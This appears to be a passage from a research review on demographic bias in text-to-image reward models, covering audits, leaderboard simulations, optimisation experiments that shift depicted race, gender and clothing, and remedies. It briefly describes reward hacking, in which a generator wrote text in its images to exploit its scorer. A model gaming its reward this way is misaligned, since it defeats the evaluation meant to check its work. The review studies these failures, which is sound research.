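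Xu's title claims more than these tables support. On real faces, choosing the best of four still shifted skin tone significantly with two scorers, towards darker skin with PickScore and towards lighter skin with HPSv2. HPSv2 also showed no preference for unaltered images, whether Xu changed the skin, background, hue or sharpness. It gave slightly higher scores to lighter versions of White faces and to darker versions of Black faces. These effects were tiny, and each group had only 30 faces, but HPSv2 was the only scorer with group differences that remained significant after correction. PickScore did not consistently favour unaltered images either, since it scored strongly blurred photographs higher than sharp ones.

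The audit also can't refute the racial rankings, as Xu acknowledges. It measures how scores respond to changes in one person's skin tone, not how they differ between people. Lightening a Black man's skin by 15 points doesn't turn his photograph into one of a White man, because his hair and facial features stay the same. The audit would also miss the bias of a scorer that gave every White person a one-point bonus but penalised any edit to a photograph. The original version of each photograph would still score highest, and the bonus would cancel when Xu subtracted the original's score.

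Xu attributes the large synthetic effect mainly to differences in lighting and composition that accompany skin tone in images from Stable Diffusion XL. Those differences could explain gaps between separately generated portraits, but the asymmetry comes from edits within a single portrait, where lighting and composition stay fixed. Perhaps Stable Diffusion XL renders skin too brightly or too smoothly for the predictor, so darkening it improves the picture. Whatever its cause, the asymmetry matters for the rankings by race because they also rely on synthetic counterfactual sets. Repeating the test with photographs of real people would avoid the reliance on synthetic images, but different people can't be matched as closely as edited copies of one portrait.

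The effect of body shape is especially hard to isolate. When Xu stretched or narrowed the torsos in generated pictures, scores fell in both directions. They fell as the amount of distortion increased (correlation −0.40) and had almost no correlation with measured body width, so the result doesn't establish a preference for average bodies. In a small pilot with photographs of 62 athletes, the apparent effect of body shape on two scorers' ratings was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for height, sex and type of sport.

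### Attractive faces

People's judgements of attractiveness can depend on age, gender and race, although attractiveness is not itself a demographic category. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether attractiveness affects judgements of image quality. Each of their 47 raters ranked 20 sets of four faces. The raters believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some raters ranked the images by fidelity or quality and others by aesthetic preference, and all then rated each face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

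The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in generated faces couldn't affect it. For each rater, Mannering and colleagues averaged how much more attractive the higher-ranked photograph was than the other. This average was significantly above zero under both instructions ($p=0.0018$ for fidelity and $p=0.0006$ for aesthetic preference), which means raters tended to favor the more attractive photograph. The bias was stronger under the aesthetic instruction ($p=0.028$).

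These p-values don't measure the size of the effect. The raters also judged attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so a high ranking may have made a face seem more attractive. Ratings from separate people would have avoided this. Differences in lighting or focus between two photographs might also have affected the results, although none of the photographs used had a blurry label in the dataset.

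To estimate the possible effect on leaderboards, Mannering and colleagues simulated Elo ratings, which many leaderboards compute from pairwise votes. They matched the less attractive real photograph in each set (average attractiveness rating 34) against the more attractive generated face (68). After 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces led by about 124 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real photographs were more attractive (64 against 54), the real photographs led by only 12 points.

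The gap in attractiveness was 34 points in one match-up and 10 in the other, so the two are not symmetrical. They show that looks can outweigh a difference in realism in deliberately chosen pairs. Many prompts on an actual leaderboard don't involve faces, so looks probably distort the votes there much less. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability, not as an estimate of current distortion.

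They then checked whether scorers show the same bias. They used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 celebrity portraits, which produced 16,000 images. They scored these with five preference scorers trained on human comparisons: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS. For every scorer except ImageReward, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did.

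| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby (−0.58), oval face (0.49) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young (0.56), oval face (0.55) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face (0.47), chubby (−0.45) |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose (0.49), chubby (−0.46) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39), necklace (−0.34) |

An edit for attractiveness may also change age, make-up or picture quality, so the correlations can't fully isolate attractiveness. Real photographs provide a partial check. Mannering and colleagues concentrated on HPSv3 because its training data included real images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in two sets of photographs, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in score. These data can't rule out that attractive celebrities also have better photographers.

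The link is usually weaker in ordinary generated pictures. On 9,000 portraits from each of five generators, correlations between predicted attractiveness and the scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. These scores also depended on each picture's detailed prompt, which leaves less room for looks to affect them. But the bias can still outweigh visible defects. In one example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated an attractive woman with misshapen irises, and the much newer GPT-Image-2 generated a less attractive version without obvious flaws. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older model's picture higher.

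### What a filter keeps

Audits of matched images try to isolate the cause of a score. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, instead examined what happens when developers filter a large web collection with the aesthetic predictor. The LAION-Aesthetics Dataset contains about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. Many developers use only the part that scores at least 6.5, about 625,000 images. For each of a list of words about identity, the audit compared how often captions mention it in the high-scoring part and in the whole dataset:

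$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{score}\ge6.5)}{P(\text{word})}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the filter keeps a word at the average rate, positive if it keeps the word more often, and negative if it keeps it less often. Dividing by $P(\text{word})$ corrects for how common the word was before filtering.

Of all the caption words, those for women were most strongly associated with passing the filter, and they appeared in the captions of 15,706 high-scoring images. Images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than average to pass. The word "gay" or "gays" appeared in the captions of only 102 high-scoring images, "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20, and "non-binary" in none. The filter also favoured images with captions about Hindus, Buddhists and Christians over those with captions about Jews and Muslims. Whatever the reason for the scores, a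 generator trained on the filtered images would learn from a different mix of people than the larger collection contains.

Taylor and colleagues searched captions, not the images themselves. Images labelled African or Asian passed the filter more often than those labelled Caucasian or European, but few captions describe someone as White, so most White people in the collection probably have no such label. Searching for "white" doesn't help, because it also finds white dresses and walls. Images whose captions mention women may also differ in other ways, such as including more professional portraits and art prints. The audit therefore shows an effect of filtering, but not that the scorer rates equally good images differently by race or gender.

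In a second test, on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the predictor gave a score of at least 6 to about a fifth of the museum's European paintings but to none of its 6,191 works from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. But many of those works are sculptures and objects, and the predictor generally scores flat, realistic pictures higher. It also gave low scores to European and American abstract paintings in the WikiArt collection. A preference for realism therefore explains part of the cultural gap, but it still disadvantages traditions that produced few realistic paintings.

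### Rater preferences or frequency in the data?

A scorer can acquire a demographic bias in at least two ways. The people who labeled its training data may have preferred pictures of one group, or the scorer may have learned how often a group appears with certain words. Choosing different raters would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

CLIP's training suggests how frequency can produce the occupational gaps. CLIP learned to match images with their own captions instead of with other captions. In the ideal case, the best score for image $x$ and caption $c$ is, apart from a constant,

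$$s^\star(x,c)=\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}$$

which is the same kind of quantity as PMI. A group that is common everywhere gains nothing, because its frequency appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It gains only if it is more common with a particular caption than elsewhere.

Suppose women appear in half of all portraits but in 90% of those with captions about nurses. If an image shows only a face, a woman scores $\log(0.9/0.5)=0.59$ for "nurse" and a man scores $\log(0.1/0.5)=-1.61$, a gap of 2.2. If the image also shows a nurse's uniform, and 88% of people pictured in that uniform are women, gender contributes only $\log(0.9/0.88)$ for a woman and $\log(0.1/0.12)$ for a man, and the gap falls to 0.2. Once the clothes identify the job, gender adds little information about which caption belongs to the image. This would explain why Abdel Magid and colleagues found larger gaps for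 pictures of faces alone than for pictures of people at work.

The same mechanism could favour White faces even for neutral prompts. If captions mention race mainly when the subject isn't White, then White people make up a larger share of images captioned "a person" than of all images. An ideal CLIP would score a White face higher for that caption even if no rater preferred White faces. This fits the slight advantage for White subjects that Cai and colleagues measured in CLIP itself. The mechanism doesn't explain why men's faces scored higher for some jobs that mostly women hold, unless web captions mention those jobs disproportionately with men.

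HPSv2.0 and PickScore both start from CLIP and are then trained on human choices, so comparing them with CLIP shows what that training changed. The score gap between men and women went from −0.07 in CLIP to +0.60 in HPSv2.0, but stayed almost the same in PickScore. HPSv2.0's shift probably comes from its preference data, since word frequencies that CLIP had already learned could hardly explain it.

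Cai and colleagues also examined those data, counting which image annotators chose when one showed a man and the other a woman. In HPSv2's dataset, annotators favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured women for 11 of 18. The directions of these preferences match those of the two scorers, but the counts are weak evidence on their own. If each activity were equally likely to favour men or women, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPSv2's dataset and 48% for Pick-a-Pic.

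Their evidence about race is harder to interpret. White people made up 43% of the preferred group in HPSv2's data and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, which Cai and colleagues describe as a strong preference. But if White people also appeared in 43% of the images annotators chose from, annotators picked them no more often than chance would predict. A preference scorer learns from which image wins each comparison, so a group's share of the winners doesn't by itself show whether the scorer learned to favor that group. In the FLUX test, HPSv2.0 gave White subjects the lowest scores despite their large share of the preferred images in its data.

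Attractiveness provides the clearest evidence that scorers inherit bias from human raters, because Mannering and colleagues found the bias in people as well as in scorers. CLIP's scores correlated most strongly with other attributes, such as make-up and eyebrows, while the preference scorers that start from CLIP correlated most strongly with attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues also use the aesthetic predictor as a control without human preference data. It is a poor control because LAION fitted it to human ratings, though mostly not of faces.

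ImageReward's scores had the weakest link with attractiveness, and its developers had asked annotators to judge fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness rather than personal taste. This is consistent with the effect of wording in the rater study. But ImageReward ranked White subjects highest, so instructions that reduce one bias may leave another in place, especially if the racial ranking comes from the network's earlier training.

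The two sources can also combine. Suppose a generator was trained on many White faces and draws them more accurately than others. Raters who care only about quality will then choose the White faces more often, and the scorer may learn to reward White faces instead of accurate drawing. It would then underrate equally good pictures of other groups, even though no rater was prejudiced. To separate this from prejudice, researchers could have similar raters compare equally well-made pictures of different groups, then run the scorer on the same pictures. If the scorer showed a gap and the raters didn't, the raters' taste couldn't be the cause. Mannering and colleagues tested both raters and scorers for attractiveness, but none of these audits tested both for race.

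## What happens to the people depicted when a biased scorer is optimised?

When a scorer favours one group over another, optimising an image for that score can change the person depicted, whereas scoring an existing image leaves it unchanged. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with ReNO, which raises an image's score by adjusting its seed. They used three generators that produce an image in one step: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a distilled version of PixArt-α. Each search ran for 100 rounds on a single scorer, which was PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP or the aesthetic predictor.

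### Sexualised pictures from ordinary prompts

The first experiment used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The roughly 500 prompts covered two genders, six ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or standing next to a sheep, and none were sexual. A classifier for unsafe content rated each picture before and after the search as neutral, low, medium or high, and any rating above neutral counted as sexualised. A second measure was the share of the visible person that was bare skin below the face.

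PickScore had the largest effect, raising the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. The largest single increase, 25 points, came from PickScore with PixArt-α. In the example pictures, clothes disappear and poses become sexual as the score rises. On SD-Turbo, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor also raised the rate more for women than for men.

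Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers of this kind may flag some groups' bodies more readily than others. If the classifier flags a woman in a swimsuit but not a man in swimming trunks, it will exaggerate the gap. The skin measure, which requires no judgement about indecency, also shows a gap in the same direction.

PickScore's training data are a likely cause. Liu, Li and colleagues noted the many sexual prompts in Pick-a-Pic, and an earlier investigation cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material there. If users who typed sexual prompts usually picked the more explicit image, PickScore could have learned to score bare skin highly for other prompts too. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary the training data.

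### Finding seeds for every group

The second experiment asked whether the search changes a person's race or gender when the prompt mentions neither. It needed, for example, a picture of a Black woman made from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Random seeds rarely give such pictures, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for suitable seeds:

1. FLUX drew three reference pictures from a full description, such as "photo of a Black female doctor", for each of the 120 combinations of four races, two genders and 15 jobs.
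2. Starting from a random seed, the program spent 200 rounds moving the picture's CLIP vector towards the references and matching descriptions, and away from unwanted ones such as the opposite gender. In this stage the prompt still included the gender.
3. It spent another 200 rounds doing the same with the neutral prompt.
4. ReNO then started from the resulting seed and raised the score under that neutral prompt.

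To label race and gender in the pictures generated before and after step 4, they used the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of people who stated their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP vectors of each group's portraits and gave each generated picture the label of the group whose average was closest to the picture's own vector.

The seed search often failed. Of 1,800 starting pictures, the classifier labelled 1,114 White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino, whereas equal success across the groups would have given 450 of each. The generators evidently have a strong default towards White faces, and a seed that took 400 rounds to find may be fragile. Almost any further adjustment could return it to a White face, whatever the scorer rewards.

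### Drift towards White faces

A control run called Incompression helps test this. Its score comes from a fixed formula for the amount of fine detail in an image. The formula has no training data, so it can't have learned anything about race. According to the main text, the score rewards detail, but the formula in the appendix penalises it. The table compares Incompression with the five scorers. The starting value for the last column was 62%.

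| Score maximised | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | White to another group | White share of all pictures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 0.9% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 3.3% | 90% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 13.4% | 67% |
| Incompression (control) | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 9.7% | 61% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 21.6% | 54% |
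| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 36.4% | 44% |

Averaged over the three non-White groups, the person depicted became White in 89.2% of pictures with HPSv2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. The control, which involved no learned preference, averaged 19.6%. Relative to the control, the effect was very large for HPSv2 and ImageReward and moderate for CLIP, which changed Latino faces to White almost no more often than the control did.

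PickScore and the aesthetic predictor averaged 21.0% and 19.9%, about the same as the control. Optimising for either one also changed more faces from White to non-White than from non-White to White, so the White share of all pictures fell. The claim that optimisation makes people White therefore holds for only some scorers.

The control may have moved the seeds less far than HPSv2 did, and a seed that barely moves will produce much the same face. A fairer comparison would stop every run at the same distance from its starting seed. But the aesthetic predictor changed the race label of more than a third of the White faces, so it clearly moved many seeds a long way, and it still produced fewer White faces. The generators' default therefore can't fully explain the HPSv2 and ImageReward results.

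The results mostly agree with the audits of existing images, in which HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that this ranking could directly explain the drift. In Xu's audit, however, HPSv2 scored darker versions of synthetic portraits slightly higher, so the search may be responding to facial features, hair or setting more than to skin tone.

Another worry is that the classifier uses CLIP, as did the seed search. A search on a CLIP-based scorer could push a picture's CLIP vector towards the White average without changing the face much. If this were the main cause, PickScore should have shown the same drift as its close relative HPSv2, and the BLIP-based ImageReward should have shown less. The published examples also show visibly different people. Labels from human viewers would still be useful, because a classifier that compares whole hospital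 scenes with plain studio portraits will make mistakes.

Gender changed as well. ImageReward turned more than 39% of the pictures labelled female into pictures labelled male, and CLIP more than 26%.

### Running the search in reverse

Abdel Magid and colleagues also reversed the search so that it minimised the score. The results differed greatly between the two directions, which suggests that fragile seeds were not the only cause of the drift. With HPSv2 as the scorer, 12% of Black faces kept their label under maximisation and 74% under minimisation. The share of White faces that became Black was 0.2% under maximisation and 16% under minimisation.

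Fragility still seems to play some part. Even when the score was minimised, an average of 25% of non-White faces became White with HPSv2 and 30% with ImageReward, while the reversed control turned only 11% White. Minimising a quality score can also spoil a face, which makes its label less reliable. The large difference between the two directions is good evidence that the scorer influences the race of the faces, but the exact percentages depend on this unusual set-up.

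The set-up most resembles a tool that "enhances" an existing picture. A user who runs such a tool on a portrait of a Black doctor expects a better picture of the same person. The set-up is much less like training, because ReNO optimises a single image as far as it can, while training changes weights used for every prompt, often with a KL penalty. ReNO also usually sums four scorers, which might dilute the bias of any one of them.

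### Training a video model on a biased scorer

Cai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from training, although their generator makes videos. They took a fast model distilled from VideoCrafter-2 and tuned it on HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 or PickScore, backpropagating the score's gradient through the decoded frames. They then generated videos from prompts such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen", covering seven ethnic groups and 42 activities. They labelled the gender and ethnicity shown by a vote of three vision-language models. On a sample of 400 videos, the votes correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

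To test whether the scorer's preference causes the change, they also built two biased scorers. They trained each one on 2.94 million pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, matched for activity and ethnic group. The picture of the man was always labelled as preferred in one dataset, and the picture of the woman in the other. The second column below shows how much higher each scorer rated men than women in still images, in standard deviations.

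| Scorer used for tuning | Men's average score minus women's | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

Optimising for each scorer shifted the videos in the direction of that scorer's bias. The two purpose-built scorers differed only in the direction of their gender preference, so the result is hard to explain by anything else in the training.

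The size of a scorer's bias is a poor predictor of the size of the change. HPSv2.1 rated women only 0.10 higher than men, yet tuning on it cut the share of men by 29 points, more than tuning on the scorer built to favour women did. Scores of FLUX photographs may not predict scores of video frames, and because the base model already produced 90% men, tuning could not increase that share by much. A developer can audit a scorer to learn which way the gender balance is likely to move, but has to count people in the tuned model's output to learn how far.

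Combining scorers makes the effect even harder to predict. T2V-Turbo, a released model tuned from VideoCrafter-2 on HPSv2.1 and two video-and-text scorers, showed more men than its base model (92% against 88%). Tuning on HPSv2.1 alone had made the distilled model show fewer men.

### Did training make the videos whiter?

The results for ethnicity are less clear than the published summary suggests. Cai and colleagues measured how far White people's share of the videos exceeded an equal share, using prompts that said only "a person". Tuning on HPSv2.1 reduced this excess from 0.64 to 0.43, which they describe as an improvement in balance.

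However, the published values add up correctly only if "an equal share" means equal among the groups that appeared. An equal share was then 25% for the base model, which showed four groups, and 50% for the HPSv2.1 model, which showed two. Adding these shares to the published values gives White shares of 89% before tuning and 93% after tuning on HPSv2.1. The same conversion gives 87% for HPSv2.0 and 88% for PickScore.

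White people already dominated the base model's videos, and tuning changed their share by no more than four percentage points. With neutral prompts, neither HPSv2 version produced any videos of Black or East Asian people, but the base model had produced only about 12 out of 420. A base model with a more even mix would be a far better test of whether tuning causes the drift that ReNO did.

Tuning also made the depicted gender more consistent within videos. In the base model, 88.5% of videos showed the same gender in every sampled frame, compared with 98.3% after tuning on HPSv2.0. This is a technical improvement, since a person shouldn't change from frame to frame, but the tuned model also showed more men.

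### Younger, more feminine and more attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp, and a small diffusion model of celebrity faces on PickScore with DRaFT. After each of three passes through the training data, they scored 5,000 generated faces using a network they had trained on attractiveness ratings of real photographs. The average attractiveness score rose for both generators as training went on.

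In a comparison of 1,000 faces that the celebrity model made from the same seeds before and after tuning, the faces became younger and more feminine, and many that a classifier had labelled non-White became White. This is the closest there is to evidence that training an image generator causes race convergence. However, the comparison has no control run like Incompression, and in a generator that draws mostly White celebrities, almost any disturbance would turn more non-White faces White than the reverse. Another reason for caution is that PickScore showed no overall drift towards White faces in the seed experiment.

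They also ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". PixArt-α could draw such faces at first, with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds the average was 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, average attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 receives the prompt along with the picture, so an attractive face should lose points for not matching the prompt, but it evidently gained more for its looks than it lost.

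The same thing happened with "a photo of a face" and "a photo of an attractive face". If someone asks for an ordinary-looking character for a story, the optimisation will undo the request. Across 300 pictures from the three prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. All 300 were White both before and after, so this run can't show anything about race.

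Optimising ImageReward pushed images of women towards men in one experiment, while optimising HPSv2.1 pushed images of men towards women in another. The direction in which preference tuning changes the people depicted therefore depends on the scorer, and for HPSv2 even on the release.

### Changing the instructions to raters

Raters favoured attractive faces less when they judged fidelity, but changing their instructions had little effect on its own in the simulated leaderboards. The attractive generated faces led the less attractive real ones by 131 Elo points under the aesthetic instruction and by 117 under the fidelity instruction, which correspond to winning about 68% and 66% of comparisons.

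Mannering and colleagues think the collection procedure for ImageReward deserves study, because its annotators described each picture and rated its quality before ranking it. Raters who took longer over the survey also tended to show less bias, though the relationship was not statistically significant. To test properly whether the procedure affects bias, researchers would need to collect two preference datasets that differ only in procedure, train a scorer on each, and tune a separate copy of the same generator with each scorer.

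### Correcting the scores

The other remedy from Mannering and colleagues leaves the scorer alone and adjusts its output. If $S$ is the original score and $A$ the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

They choose the two constants to minimise

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2+\lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other. In practice, $\beta_0$ is negative for a scorer that overrates attractive faces, so the formula subtracts more from the scores of more attractive faces.

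They set the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested the result on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, no corrected correlation was above 0.11.

That is a good result for rating finished pictures. Tuning a generator on the corrected score would be a much harder test, because the generator could exploit errors in the correction. The attractiveness network matched the labels on only 81% of its validation photographs. A generator could learn to draw faces that people find attractive but the network doesn't, and these would get the bonus for attractiveness without the deduction. The correction also has to be switched off when a prompt asks for an attractive face.

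### Pushing back or rewarding balance

A perfectly neutral scorer would not produce balanced pictures either, because under a KL penalty, images with equal scores keep the base model's proportions. A generator that shows 90% men would continue to do so. Cai and colleagues make a similar argument for using a scorer biased the other way, and their scorer reduced the share of men to 65%.

Such a scorer can balance one activity and overcorrect another. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, a bonus $g$ for women multiplies the odds that an image shows a woman by $e^{g/\beta}$. Turning 90% men into an even split takes a factor of 9, but the same bonus would give 90% women for an activity that the base model already splits evenly. Cai and colleagues found that activities respond differently, with sleeping, stretching and reading among the most sensitive. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective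 stops the shift at an even split.

A reward for statistical parity, meaning chosen shares for each group, has the balance itself as its target. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) used one for skin tone in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, an early attempt to train on fairness along with human preference and composition. A simple version of such a reward is

$$R=-\sum_a(\hat p_a-q_a)^2$$

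where $\hat p_a$ is the share of group $a$ in a batch and $q_a$ is the target share. With a target of half men and half women, a batch of seven men and one woman gets −0.28, a batch of six and two gets −0.125, and an even batch gets 0. Once the batch is balanced, there is nothing more to gain by adding women.

This reward is calculated for the batch as a whole, so GRPO cannot use it to favour one image in a group over another. A developer can instead compare several batches, or reward each image for how much it changes its batch's reward. The second option resembles DiverseGRPO's bonus for rare clusters, but with demographic groups instead of visual clusters.

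Someone also has to choose which demographic shares to aim for. Equal shares, shares that match a country's population and shares that match an occupation are all defensible, but they conflict. Cai and colleagues use equal shares to detect bias, but say they are not claiming that the world is or should be that way.

The generator can also exploit the classifier that counts the groups, since that is a learned model too. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried labelling their pictures by skin tone and found the estimates highly sensitive to lighting and shading. A generator trained for parity of skin tone could therefore improve its reward by making the lighting in its images darker. Parity also doesn't solve the PickScore problem, because a batch can contain equal numbers of men and women while the women wear far less clothing than the men. Preventing that requires a separate penalty for sexual content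 that the prompt didn't request, with the results checked separately for women and men.

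## Is demographic bias a separate problem from reward hacking and mode collapse?

Abdel Magid and colleagues treat the fairness of scorers as a separate question from the already known problems of reward hacking, mode collapse and catastrophic forgetting. In catastrophic forgetting, tuning makes the generator lose skills such as counting. They found only two earlier studies on the demographics of scorers and their training data, one of which was about video.

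A gap in the literature doesn't prove that the problems are separate. Abdel Magid and colleagues themselves suggest that the tendency to score dominant groups higher may be part of a broader problem that limits the variety of generated images.

| | Reward hacking | Loss of variety | Demographic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | The scorer's errors | The objective, which rates each image alone | The scorer's values, learned from raters' choices or from captions |
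| Is optimisation needed? | Yes, although the errors exist beforehand | Yes | No |
| Can one image show it? | Often | No, it takes several images of one prompt | No, it takes matched images or a count over many |
| Test | People or an unrelated held-out scorer rate the images | Distances between images from different seeds | Scores of matched images, then a count of the people shown before and after tuning |
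| Remedy | A scorer without the error, or less optimisation | A reward for differences within a group of images, or a closer tie to the base model | Corrected scores or preference data, plus a reward for group shares if the base model is skewed |

"Demographic bias" can mean that a scorer gives higher scores to pictures of some demographic groups, or that a generator shows some groups more often. The table puts both in one column. A biased scorer can skew a generator's output, but each problem can exist without the other.

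### Cases that separate the three

A model can hack its reward and still produce varied images. The DDPO generator exploited LLaVA's scoring by writing "sixx ttutttas" above its turtles, but its images still varied, and they showed no people. GARDO provides a milder, measured example. After training on GenEval, its images were more varied than the base model's but scored slightly lower on the held-out HPSv3.

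Variety can also disappear without any hacking. The lemma that Jena and colleagues proved applies to a scorer that makes no mistakes. Suppose such a scorer rates pictures for "a photo of a doctor", and the generator settles on the one that scores highest. That picture shows one person, with one apparent race and one apparent gender. Full collapse on a prompt about people therefore produces a demographic skew even if the scorer has no bias. An auditor who only counts the people in the pictures generated after training can't tell whether collapse or a biased scorer caused the skew.

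A biased scorer can do harm without anyone tuning a generator on it. When developers filter a web collection with the aesthetic predictor, they change which people appear in a future model's training data. No generator has exploited the scorer, because every picture that passes existed before the scorer did, and the remaining pictures can still be very different from one another. The strictest part of the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset keeps about one image in 1,900, and at that threshold a gap in average scores that looks negligible in an audit can matter a good deal. If scores follow a bell curve and one group's average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher, that group's images pass about 43% more often.

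A generator can also show mostly one group even when its scorer is fair, because the base model already did. Balanced output doesn't prove that the scorer is fair either, since a scorer biased towards women can offset a base model that mostly draws men.

If mode collapse and demographic bias had a common cause, with scorers simply rewarding whatever is typical, the scorers that reduce variety should also turn faces White. PickScore doesn't fit that pattern. GRPO training on PickScore cut the DreamSim distance between images by more than 40%, but noise optimisation on PickScore turned non-White faces White about as often as the control did. The two experiments used different generators and methods, so they can't rule out a common cause for other scorers, and HPSv2 would fit the pattern better.

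### How a biased scorer and a skewed base model combine

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how the causes interact. Suppose a base model shows group A in 60% of its pictures for some prompt and group B in 40%. The pictures are equally good, but the scorer gives every picture of group A 0.1 more. With $\beta=0.05$, the odds of group A become

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{0.1/0.05}=1.5\times7.39\approx11.1$$

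so group A appears in about 92% of the pictures. The share depends heavily on the strength of the penalty:

| $\beta$ | Group A's share, biased scorer | Group A's share, neutral scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 60% |

A KL penalty therefore limits what a biased scorer can do, but it preserves the base model's own skew.

At $\beta=0.05$, the scorer's bias alone would have turned an even split into 88%. The two causes multiply the odds, the base model by 1.5 and the scorer by 7.4, which together give 92%. An auditor who knows the base model's shares can therefore separate the two effects.

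Cai and colleagues go further and argue that a neutral scorer "would merely reinforce existing imbalances". The formula supports only the weaker claim that a neutral scorer would preserve them, but real training may increase them. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with equal rewards for two answers, it usually converged on the answer that was more likely at the start. Similarly, if early batches contain more pictures of group A, training could amplify that imbalance.

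Methods that prevent collapse don't necessarily remove the bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its probability. Without a KL penalty, each outcome's share then becomes proportional to its reward. If a developer treats groups A and B as the two outcomes and they score 1.0 and 0.9, group A ends up with 53% of the images and group B with 47%. This removes the base model's skew and most of the amplification, but the group the scorer prefers still appears more often.

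The result also depends on the score's zero point. Subtracting 0.8 from both scores leaves the gap unchanged but turns the split into 67% and 33%. Training a preference scorer doesn't determine the zero point, so the scores alone can't justify either split.

### Why representation needs a score for the whole set

No single picture can represent several groups equally. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a training objective. A classifier gives each image one score for each group, such as 0.9 for group A and 0.1 for group B. Adding those scores would give every image a total of 1, leaving training with nothing to improve. Onoda and colleagues instead take a set of $k$ images, find the highest score for each group, and add up these maxima. An image then earns credit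 for a group only if it is the set's best example of that group.

When every image clearly belongs to one group and group $d$ has share $q_d$, the expected total is

$$\sum_d\big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big]$$

This is the average number of groups that appear in a set. With four images, the average is 1.84 for the 60:40 generator, 1.88 for an even split and 1.29 for the 92:8 generator. The incentive is therefore strong when a group has almost vanished and weak when the split is already close to even. For $k=1$ the average is always 1, so scoring images one at a time can't correct a skew. For any larger $k$, and without a KL penalty, equal shares are the only optimum.

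Onoda and colleagues first tested their set objective on synthetic data with nine clusters, where training raised the share of the rarest cluster from 1% to 11%. They then tested it on colours in generated images, so that errors in a learned classifier couldn't affect the result. They scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images for seven colour types, such as red, warm and dark grey, then took the best score for each colour in a batch of 12 images and averaged the seven. The average was 0.236 for the base model, 0.227 for GRPO with each image scored on its own, and 0.370 for the set objective.

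They then replaced the colours with perceived race and gender. They measured the results with a Fairness Score, which is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one group appears. The 60:40 generator would score 0.80 and the 92:8 generator 0.17. Their method raised the score by 0.22 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 on FLUX.1-dev, while measures of quality and fit to the prompt held up. Two of the three classifiers that labelled the people were not used in training, so the gain didn't come only from exploiting the training classifier.

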